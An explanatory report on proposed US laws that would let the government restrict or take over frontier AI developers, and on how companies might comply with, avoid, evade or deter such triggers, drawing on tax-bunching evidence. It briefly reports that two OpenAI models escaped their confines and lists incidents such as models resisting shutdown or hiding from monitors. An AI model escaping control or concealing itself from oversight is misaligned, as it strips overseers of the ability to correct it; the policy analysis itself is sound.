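# How AI companies could avoid or pre-empt a government takeover trigger

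## What a state-control trigger is and which ones have been proposed

A state-control trigger is a condition set in advance that, once met, lets a government restrict, direct or take over a company. Under a 1991 US law, for example, regulators must normally put a bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days if its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets or less. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress proposed similar conditions for the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

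A developer that anticipates a state-control trigger can respond before reaching it. It can stay below the threshold, split its activity, lobby for a different threshold, restructure, move abroad or prepare to sue. It can also offer concessions in place of control, or become so useful to the government or so embedded in the economy that officials hesitate to apply the rule. Which responses could work depends on what the government would gain once the threshold is reached and how the law measures a developer's closeness to it.

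### Degrees of control

The mildest form of state control, in terms of ownership, is an emergency order. The government suspends or restricts a model's training, internal use or release but leaves the owners in place. The *FRONTIER Act* and the *AI Kill Switch Act*, both U.S. House bills from July 2026, would create this power.

Under compelled supply, the company has to work for the state. The main US instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for the same purpose. The company stays in private hands, and the government pays for what it receives. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. It is unsettled whether a priority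 order could force a developer to build a model it does not already sell, or to drop its conditions of use. The Act sets no numerical threshold that a developer could plan to stay just below, because the president decides what national defence requires.

A government that owns shares in a company is entitled to part of its profits and, if the shares carry votes, has a say in its decisions. The second Trump administration has bought stakes in more than twenty companies with public money, according to LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*. By June 2026, members of the administration were discussing stakes in AI companies, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

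Full takeover, or nationalisation, puts the whole company under state ownership. Lawyers call it expropriation if the state takes the property from private owners, with or without compensation. S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, mentions "nationalization or other strategic measures" as an option if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise, according to the bill's text as reproduced on Congress.wiki. The bill would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, but would not itself nationalise any company. The Secretary of Energy would have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

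### Kinds of line

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest threshold to apply in advance. Developers budget their computing before training starts, so they can estimate whether a model will cross it. But compute measures an input rather than capability. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold today can match one that needed far more operations a few years ago.

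Revenue and spending thresholds use accounts that companies already keep and auditors already check. They track size more closely than danger, and a revenue test alone misses a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell. The AI Kill Switch Act measures compute in dollars, covering systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. As a rough guide, an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, rents for about $3 an hour and sustains some 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, so $100 million buys about 5 × 10^25 operations. That number grows as computing gets cheaper, while a threshold set in operations stays fixed until someone changes it.

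A capability line is based on what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. This comes closest to what legislators worry about, but somebody has to test for it. Tests can understate what a model can do, and a developer may learn the result only after paying for the training. An incident line is crossed when an event occurs, such as a death or a model resisting shutdown. The evidence is firmer, but the harm may already have happened, and the company may be the only party that knows about the incident.

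The two July bills combine these criteria. Compute or money determines which companies the law covers, and a finding of risk or an incident determines when the government may act against one of them. A developer below the size threshold is exempt, and one above it can only try to avoid giving the government grounds for an order.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. They had shortened it from a discussion draft. The bill sorts developers into three tiers and adds up the money of a developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

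| Tier | Line | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports on new models; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit; registration |
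| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The emergency power in Section 8 applies to all three tiers, so even a developer with no revenue could receive an order. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement.

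The definition of catastrophic risk has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
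- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft in a person, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means present or impending, so the Secretary need not wait for anyone to come to harm.

The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary determines in writing that the danger leaves no time for this. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Within the first 10 days, the developer may apply for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must make the full written finding and issue a final order before the provisional one expires.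 A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time, and the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

Courts may not review a provisional order until a final order exists, except on constitutional claims. Challenges to a final order go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Each violation can cost up to $10 million, and every day counts as a separate violation. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both.

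Section 8 would narrow the federal government's options by becoming the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration acting on another ground, such as military need, would keep its other powers. The section does not transfer shares or assets to the government.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

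Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped their confines, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

This bill gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. It covers companies that offer outsiders access to a system above the $100 million compute threshold and that, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop their systems and cut off users.

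The Secretary can issue an order only after a "covered incident" outside structured testing. The bill lists interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage. The harm threshold is therefore much lower than in the FRONTIER Act, and some of the listed incidents need not harm anyone, but the Secretary cannot act on a forecast. The measures named in the bill, such as suspending access or shutting a system down, all apply to systems in operation and do not include a halt to training.

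The bill sets no expiration date for an order. The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration and must comply in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The penalty is up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

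### The Sanders share levy

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed something much closer to a takeover on 18 June 2026. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require a company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI to pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held 50% of each class of its equity. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, leaving the existing owners with half of the company. The company would owe tax at the same rate on any shares it issued later, including shares for employees.

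AI business here includes data centres, computing equipment and advanced robotics, as well as models trained with at least 10^25 operations, so a company could owe the levy without having trained a model. The levy would not depend on a finding of danger. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from the AI business.

A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and place representatives on company boards, and those directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. With half the votes, the commission could block a resolution that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. Under the penalty clause, a company that underpaid the levy would have to raise the government's holding to 60%, which would let the commission pass such resolutions alone.

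Sen. Bernie Sanders argues in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public must share in the wealth and be able to slow the technology down. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that government presence in the boardroom would create perverse incentives, deprive consumers and businesses of new products and slow innovation.

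### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill centred on a capability threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the proposal, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Because a system that only matches human performance would qualify, the threshold is lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

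The superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders would also cover systems with "precursor" characteristics. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Development of the most advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public release.

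The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the ban would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. For owners, this could be worse than nationalisation with compensation, although the state would not run the business afterwards. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department of AI* (Associated Press), judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

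### The law in force

None of the four bills had become law by early December 2026. In late summer, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill of that name as in committee. If the four bills are not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

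No US law in force transfers an AI developer to the state when its model crosses a capability threshold. The Defense Production Act lets the government compel supply, but it does not transfer ownership. An executive order of June 2026 provides for government review of AI models, but participation is voluntary for companies. A supply-chain-risk designation, which is at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, bars a supplier from specified government work but gives the state no control over the company. The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further by letting the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but it does not transfer ownership either.

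Nobody has therefore been able to observe how a developer behaves as it approaches a takeover trigger. The direct evidence is about how AI companies have dealt with lesser matters, namely reporting thresholds, draft bills and government contracts. Most of the other evidence is by analogy with firms that keep themselves just under a tax or regulatory threshold, oil and mining companies that faced expropriation, and court cases over seized property. The evidence from firms that stay under thresholds probably applies best, because limiting a company's size to avoid a tax or regulation is much the same in any industry. Expropriation is a looser comparison because a mine can't be moved, while the owner of a trained model can copy its files to another country if the law allows it.

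## Compliance, avoidance, evasion and deterrence

A developer facing a takeover law could train a weaker model, train an equally dangerous one in a way that does not count toward the law's threshold, or lie about how much computing it used. Any of these might prevent a takeover, but only training a weaker model would make people safer. Of the three, only lying is illegal. A bolder developer might exceed the threshold openly and count on the government's reluctance to act.

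### Four definitions and a test

Compliance is lawful conduct that satisfies a rule and lowers the danger the rule targets. Avoidance means lawfully rearranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply. Taken literally, this definition would include shrinking a model until it is harmless, so it makes sense to keep the word for cases where the danger stays much the same. Evasion means unlawfully escaping a rule, usually by concealment or false reporting.

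In this report, a company practises deterrence when it makes a government less willing to apply a rule even though the company meets the rule's condition. Legal writers more often use the term for the effect of penalties on would-be offenders.

To tell the four apart, one can ask whether the danger falls, whether the conduct is lawful and what the company changes.

| Term | Does the danger fall? | Is the conduct lawful? | What does the company change? |
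|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Yes | Yes | Its own activity |
| Avoidance | Little or not at all | Yes | How the law measures the activity, or the rule itself |
| Evasion | Usually not | No | How the activity is measured, by hiding or misreporting it |
| Deterrence | Not necessarily | Usually, though bribery would not be | The government's willingness to apply the rule |

Tax authorities draw a similar distinction. The UK government's *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) describes evasion as always illegal and avoidance as bending the rules to gain an advantage that Parliament never intended. A takeover trigger exists to reduce some danger, so asking about that danger is a way of asking what the legislature intended.

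Lobbying fits the table least well. It has the same effect as avoidance if the new line leaves equally dangerous activity uncovered. But if the old line covered harmless models, moving it does the public little harm.

The test leaves out motive, for a reason found in US tax law. In the US Supreme Court case *Superior Oil Co. v. Mississippi ex Rel. Knox* (1930), an oil company had sold petrol to shrimp packers in Biloxi, who took it by boat to fishermen in Louisiana. Mississippi taxed petrol distributors. To make the sales look like interstate commerce, the company obtained papers from the boats' masters that listed a Louisiana fishing ground as the destination and the company as the petrol's owner until it arrived. Justice Holmes wrote that the wish to escape the tax was immaterial, because with any line in the law "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can". The company still lost,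 because the packers could do as they liked with the petrol once they had it at their wharves, so the papers had changed nothing. Holmes thought the result might have been different if an independent carrier had taken the petrol to Louisiana.

Five years later, in the tax case Gregory v. Helvering, the US Supreme Court confirmed that taxpayers may reduce or avoid tax by lawful means. It then asked whether the transaction, apart from the tax motive, was "the thing which the statute intended". An attempt at avoidance can therefore fail without being evasion. A taxpayer who loses such a case pays the tax, but an AI developer could face a takeover it had not prepared for.

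*Good Faith and Law Evasion*, by Duke University law professor Buell, would give motive more weight. Buell uses "evasion" more broadly, to include lawful side-stepping. When people change their conduct to escape a penalty, Buell argues, the law has sometimes deterred them as intended, but it has failed if the new conduct defeats the law's purpose as much as the old. Legislators who keep rewriting narrow rules may still lag behind new ways around them, and broad standards leave too much to the enforcer's discretion. Buell's remedy is a legal test for bad faith. This would make avoidance riskier for AI developers, since internal emails could become evidence of a plan to stay under a threshold. But motive is a poor guide to danger, because a company that trains a harmless model purely to escape a takeover has done what the public needed, even if it acted selfishly.

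### When staying below is what the rule intended

Legislators exempt smaller models on the assumption that they are not very dangerous. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act makes this explicit by requiring the Under Secretary to set compute and financial thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. If the compute threshold is in the right place, a developer that stays below 10^26 operations for fear of an emergency order is not doing anything the bill is meant to prevent.

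*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries, so a model just below a threshold can be almost as dangerous as one just above it. A threshold can also go out of date as training methods improve. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to consider such improvements, but only permits the official to raise the thresholds. If dangerous models became possible below a threshold, Congress would have to lower it. A developer that kept every training run at 9 × 10^25 operations could therefore move from compliance to avoidance without changing its compute budget.

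A regulator also cannot tell from a company's position near a threshold whether its conduct has changed. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error which strategies work best. When precise, machine-readable rules replaced vague ones, the share of firms whose real conduct was just inside the threshold rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. The share that appeared to be there in the regulator's measurements rose much more, from 28.1% to 40.3%. The simulation's costs and payoffs are invented, so the percentages cannot be applied to AI companies. But it illustrates how bunching, an unusual concentration of companies just on the favourable side of a threshold, can partly result from better measurement.

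### Four hard cases

A developer that trains a smaller model complies if the model is also less dangerous. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, training thresholds work only if models below them remain non-dangerous. That condition fails if better methods let the developer reach the same dangerous capability with less training. The developer can also let a small model do more computing each time it answers, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute-threshold regime attaches an obligation to that. Both are avoidance because the conduct is lawful and the danger remains, even though the training run is smaller.

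A developer might do half of the training, call the result a finished model and treat the other half as an update. This would be avoidance if the law treated each run separately, but the FRONTIER Act's aggregation rule adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications to the original run. The developer would therefore be over the threshold, much as Superior Oil owed its tax. Hiding the second stage to escape the Act's duties would be evasion.

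Splitting would not help much after an emergency order either. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers versions made by fine-tuning, pruning or merging the model, and later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs. It also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, so the developer could not avoid it by handing the work to a sister company.

**Keeping a powerful model for internal use** reduces some of the danger, because outsiders without access to the model cannot use it to build a weapon. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use versions internally that comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to change experimental code or launch training runs. If a trigger targets loss of control, keeping the model inside the company may not reduce the danger at all.

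Whether a developer can avoid a rule by withholding a model from release depends on the law. Kwon and Casper found that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill that mentions nationalisation, provides for enforcement only when a developer releases a system externally, so withholding the model could be avoidance under that bill. California's and New York's frontier AI laws address internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the EU's Act applies to internal use. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power expressly covers internal use, so withholding release would not exempt a model.

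Outsiders have few ways to learn which internal systems a developer has, which makes those systems easier to conceal. Concealing a model that the developer is legally required to report is evasion rather than avoidance.

A developer that becomes vital to the army breaks no law, and its models remain as dangerous as before, but the government becomes less willing to disrupt it. This is deterrence, whether or not the company sought military contracts for that reason. It could also be partly avoidance under the FRONTIER Act. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government, so the developer could argue that the army's own use of a model is no ground for an emergency order.

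### A condition for takeover

Deterrence works only if it changes what the government stands to gain. A simple condition for when a takeover would pay is:

*sV* − *C* > *L*

- *V* is what the company would be worth to the state if the takeover damaged nothing, including its profits and its military uses.
- *s* is the share of that value that survives seizure, between 0 and 1. Computers and model files may survive intact, but researchers can resign and customers can leave.
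- *C* is the cost of seizing the company, such as compensation, litigation, disruption, political opposition and the loss of investment from other companies that fear the same treatment.
- *L* is what the state gets by leaving the company alone. It includes taxes, services and cooperation, minus any harm that officials expect from the company in private hands, so it can be negative.

*L* should also include whatever the state could get through regulation. A government that can halt a dangerous model by emergency order has less need to own the developer, so the FRONTIER Act might make nationalisation less likely.

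Part of the cost of a seizure may fall on other countries. *Denying the Temptation to GRAB* gives the example of a South American country whose seizure of a mining property makes firms less likely to invest anywhere in South America. A government that ignores its neighbours' losses will seize too readily. The paper also argues that, before any investment takes place, the state and the firm both have an interest in reducing the losses caused by the temptation to seize. A credible promise not to seize can bring in investment that the state would otherwise lose.

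By itself, a fixed cost of seizure protects a company only up to a certain size. Suppose the state already receives a fixed share *t* of the company's value through taxes and other benefits, so that *L* = *tV*. The condition becomes (*s* − *t*)*V* > *C*. If *s* is larger than *t*, takeover becomes worthwhile for the state once *V* exceeds *C*/(*s* − *t*), and a growing company will eventually reach that size unless the cost of seizing it rises as well. If *s* is no larger than *t*, because much of the company's value would not survive a takeover or because the state already receives a generous share, takeover is not worthwhile at any size.

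The main strategies act on different terms:

| Strategy | Intended effect | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Staying below the line or splitting activity | Raises *C*, because the government needs a new legal power | Congress may pass a broader law |
| Lobbying to redefine the trigger | Raises *C* in the same way | A public backlash may lower *C* |
| Restructuring or ring-fencing | Lowers *s*, because the seized entity holds less | The business may work less well, lowering *L* |
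| Moving abroad | Lowers *s*, because staff and assets are out of reach | The home state loses taxes and cooperation, lowering *L* |
| Suing | Raises *C* through delay and compensation | Conflict may reduce cooperation, lowering *L* |
| Becoming indispensable | Raises *L*, and *C* through the risk of disruption | Raises *V* |
| Offering concessions | Raises *L* | May lead officials to ask for more |
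| Becoming entrenched early | Raises *C*, because the public depends on the company | Raises *V* |

Compliance raises *L* by reducing the harm officials expect. Evasion leaves the harm in place and misleads officials about it, so if officials found out, *L* would fall abruptly and political opposition to a takeover would probably weaken.

A trigger enacted in advance lowers *C* because the legal authority already exists. If a law leaves officials no choice, as the Sanders share levy would, the condition applies to the legislators who decide whether to pass, amend or repeal it.

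### Objections to the condition

Different parts of a government have different priorities. The army may value an uninterrupted supply of AI, the Treasury may care about revenue, and members of Congress have to think about elections. A company that has made itself valuable to one department may therefore have given another no reason to spare it. The condition can still help if it is applied to whoever makes the decision and includes only the gains and losses that person cares about, but an outsider will often have to guess what those are.

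Fear and ideology are harder to include. A legislator who believes that the public has a rightful claim to AI may favour state ownership even at a loss, and a deadly incident could persuade others to support it almost regardless of the consequences. An analyst could represent these motives by raising *V* or lowering *L*, but adjusting the terms after each takeover would make it possible to explain any outcome without being able to predict it.

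Chile's seizure of its large copper mines illustrates the problem. According to Resources' *Expropriating the Foreigner*, a constitutional amendment permitting complete expropriation passed unanimously after President Allende came to power in late 1970. It let the state deduct "excess profits" made since 1955 from the compensation, which wrote a much lower *C* into Chilean law. In October 1971 the responsible official decided that only two new mines qualified for any payment. The expectation of getting the mines cheaply could explain the unanimous vote, but national feeling could explain it equally well.

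Officials may also misjudge how much would survive a takeover. Resources noted that Chile's longer-term gain would depend on how well it ran the mines, which nobody could know at the time of the vote. With an AI developer, officials might overestimate *s* because they see that the model files are easy to copy but overlook how much depends on the people who train the next model. They could also underestimate *s* if AI systems had taken over much of the research. The company knows more about this than officials do, but it has an interest in warning that everyone would resign, so officials have reason to discount the warning even when it is true.

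## Staying just below a threshold: evidence from taxes and regulation

In France, a company must set up a works council once it has 50 employees. If owners dislike the rule, unusually many companies should have 49 employees and unusually few should have 50. Economists have looked for similar clustering just below other thresholds in tax returns, payroll records and government contracts. Their results show how people rearrange their affairs to stay below a threshold, and sometimes whether they changed anything besides the paperwork.

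Tax economists call a threshold a kink if crossing it changes only the cost of going further, as when a higher income tax rate applies only to income above a certain level. They call it a notch if the total cost jumps, so that being slightly above the threshold is much worse than being slightly below. A takeover trigger would be an extreme notch, because the owners could lose their company by crossing it.

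### How economists measure bunching

To measure how many companies stay just below a threshold because of it, a researcher has to estimate how many companies of each size there would be without the threshold, and compare that with the actual numbers. Only counting the companies just below the threshold would be misleading, because small companies outnumber large ones and people like to report round numbers.

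Emmanuel Saez pioneered the approach in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010). In US tax returns, he found clear bunching at the income where a tax credit for low earners reaches its maximum. It came from the self-employed, who have more control over the income they report than wage earners do. Kleven's 2016 review of the method, *Bunching*, links its later spread to the growing availability of government records.

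*Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) extended the method to notches, with data from about four million Pakistani income tax returns for 2006 to 2009. A version of the study in Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* sets out the steps. The researchers sort taxpayers into narrow income bands, count them, and fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands around the notch. The curve across this gap is the counterfactual. There are more taxpayers than the curve predicts just below the notch and fewer just above it. Those who moved below the notch must have come from above it, so the researchers widen the gap until the excess and the shortfall are equal.

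Legislators often set thresholds at round numbers, which people also tend to report for other reasons. Many self-employed Pakistanis reported incomes in multiples of 5,000 or 50,000 rupees, and the tax notches were also at round numbers. To separate the two effects, Kleven and Waseem measured how many people reported similar round numbers that were not notches, and counted only the bunching beyond that.

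### From the size of the spike to the size of the response

The number of extra taxpayers or companies just below a notch depends on how far people are willing to move:

*B* ≈ *h*₀ × Δ*z*

- *B* is the excess number just below the notch.
- *h*₀ is the density at the notch in the counterfactual distribution, such as the number of companies per employee of size.
- Δ*z* is the width of the range above the notch from which people move down.

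Suppose that without the French rules there would be 100 companies at each size near 50 employees. If 300 more companies than expected have 49 employees, then Δ*z* is 3, so the companies that moved down would otherwise have had 50, 51 or 52 employees. The formula is approximate because it treats the density as constant across the range.

A notch also creates a range of incomes that nobody should rationally choose, called the strictly dominated range. A self-employed Pakistani who earned one rupee more than 500,000 owed an extra 12,500 rupees in tax, so someone with an income of 505,000 took home less than someone with 500,000, usually after doing more work. The width of the range is the jump in tax divided by the share of each further rupee that the taxpayer keeps. If that share is 87.5%, the range ends about 14,300 rupees above the notch.

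Many people were in the dominated range all the same. Depending on the notch, Waseem reports, about 90% of the wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed whom the counterfactual put there had not moved. Some may not have known about the notch, and others may have found it too much trouble to adjust. If *a* is the share who do not respond, the formula becomes:

*B* ≈ *h*₀ × (1 − *a*) × Δ*z*

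With *a* at 90%, bunching would be ten times as large if everyone could adjust freely. A strong incentive can therefore produce only a small spike. The share in the dominated range fell slowly over the years, which suggests that people learn about notches or find ways to adjust. A large company with its own lawyers would presumably need less time.

### The identification problem

Economists disagree about whether bunching can reveal the size of a response. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues argued in 2021 that the usual calculation for kinks depends on how many companies of each size there would be without the threshold, which nobody can observe. In the French example, 300 extra companies could mean that 100 companies of each size moved down from a range three employees wide, or that 50 of each size moved down from a range six employees wide. All of these companies are now at the threshold,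 so the data there fit both accounts. A researcher who draws a smooth curve across the gap is assuming one of them. The problem also affects notches, although the hole above a notch provides some extra information.

*Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) accepts much of this criticism. If the distribution would otherwise have been smooth, a spike is still compelling evidence that some people responded. To estimate how much, researchers can assume a limit on how steeply the hidden part of the distribution rises or falls, and report a range of possible answers. They can also use data from a year or place without the threshold to estimate what the distribution would have looked like.

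Moore shows that a government can use the existing distribution of incomes alone to work out how moving a tax bracket threshold would affect its revenue, without knowing the size of the response. But the standard method can also exaggerate the bunching itself. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that it did so for a group of charities, and recommends following the same organisations over several years. One source of error is that some organisations drop out of the data when they face a threshold.

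A threshold that changes every year avoids much of the difficulty. Colombian public bodies may use a quick purchasing procedure for contracts below a limit, which depends on the body's budget and on the minimum wage, which the government resets each January. For bodies with the smallest budgets, the limit was 36.4 million pesos in 2024 and 39.9 million in 2025. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) compared about 512,000 purchases with the limit that applied to each.

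They found 49,631 more purchases just below the small-purchase limit than a smooth distribution would contain. This excess made up 86% of all purchases between 95% and 100% of the limit. The spike moved with the limit each year, and there was none at the previous year's limit. Bodies with larger budgets had no spike at the same peso values, and using them as the counterfactual gave similar results. In Chile, there was no bunching at one cutoff after the government abolished it in 2024. Neither round numbers nor the shape of a fitted curve could easily explain all these results. However, the officials kept purchases below the limit because they wanted an easier procedure, so the figures do not measure how strongly a company would respond to a threat to its ownership.

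### Real and reported responses

A spike shows that something has changed in the records, but different kinds of conduct can produce it:

| Response | What happens to the activity | How a researcher might detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Real shrinkage | There is less of it | Independent records show the same spike |
| Splitting | It continues in several legal entities | The spike shrinks when related entities are added together |
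| Delay | It moves to another date | Activity rises just before or after the period that counts |
| Misreporting | It continues under a false number | The spike disappears in independent records |

Only real shrinkage permanently reduces the activity. Economists have argued for more than a decade about how much of the spike just below the threshold in France reflects real shrinkage.

### France's 50-employee rules

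Besides the works council, a French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, and large collective dismissals became more expensive. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used company tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these rules cost.

The number of companies normally falls in a regular pattern, called a power law, as size increases. In the French tax records this pattern breaks at 50 employees, with unusually many companies just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. At larger sizes the regular decline resumes, but with fewer companies at every size than the pattern below 50 would predict.

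Garicano and colleagues fitted a model in which better managers run larger companies, and every company with at least 50 employees pays a hidden tax on each worker plus a fixed cost. They estimated the hidden tax from the downward shift in the number of larger companies, and it came to 2.3% of wages among manufacturers in 2000. The estimated fixed cost was negative, at about −94% of one worker's annual pay, so the total for a company with 50 employees was 50 × 2.3% − 94%, or about 21% of one worker's annual pay. Each further employee added 2.3%. In the model, a company that reached 49 employees would either stop there or accept the rules and grow to at least 59.

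The estimated hidden tax ranged from 0.7% to 5.9%, depending on how quickly the extra output from each new hire is assumed to decline as a company grows. For France as a whole, Garicano and colleagues put the loss at about 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost. Almost all of the 1.3% loss came from the burden of following the rules, and only 0.02% of GDP was lost because companies were the wrong size. This suggests that even a conspicuous spike in the number of companies just below a threshold can do little economic damage by itself.

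All this assumes that companies have roughly as many employees as they declare. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, using payroll records. Companies file these for each employee so that the social security system can work out pensions and other benefits, and errors can lead to heavy fines. When they rebuilt each company's headcount from the payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form, the spike at 49 disappeared.

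The share of companies that declared too few employees also jumped at the threshold, from about half just below 50 actual employees to about 70% at 50. Companies with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one person, companies with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that careless counting would not produce.

*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) explains why the risk was small. The labour code counted full-time equivalents over many months, with special rules for temporary and part-time staff. Workers and outside unions lacked the information to calculate this number, and employers did not have to declare it. The headcount on the tax form was a different number with no direct effect on a company's tax, so inspectors had little reason to check it. But the tax-form headcount was often public, and unions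 had little other information for finding companies that ought to have a works council.

Enforcement depended on how many employees a company declared. The share of companies with a works council in the following year rose from about 25% to 60% once declared size passed 49, but it hardly changed when actual size passed 49. Profit-sharing payments showed the same pattern. A company that was required to have a council but avoided one by declaring 49 employees was evading the law, because its legal duty depended on its actual number of employees.

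Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and thought it unlikely to matter much. France had 2,190 inspectors checking companies in 2009, about one for every 100 companies with ten or more employees, and a worker with a contract and a pension is hard to hide. They also found that investment per worker rose just below the 50-worker threshold, which suggested that companies were buying machines instead of hiring. But misreporting could produce the same pattern, because a company with 52 workers that declares 49 appears to invest 6% more per worker than it does.

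Their better objection is that measurement error in the payroll data could hide a real spike, since the official full-time-equivalent figures leave out almost a quarter of jobs. Garicano and colleagues also saw a break at 50 in payroll headcounts, though it was fainter than in the tax data. But Askenazy and colleagues avoided the problem of missing jobs by rebuilding their figures from individual employment records. Random errors in those records also wouldn't explain why companies under-declare by exactly the number needed to reach 49. Most of the spike therefore looks like misreporting.

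Some companies, though, may really have stopped growing. Among companies that actually had 50 to 55 employees, Askenazy and colleagues compared those that declared fewer than 50 with those that declared 50 or more. The gap in size between the two groups did not widen afterwards. The groups had already differed in performance for years, so the comparison was not a true experiment, but it gives no sign that under-reporters held back their growth to keep the false number plausible.

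### Avoiding scrutiny

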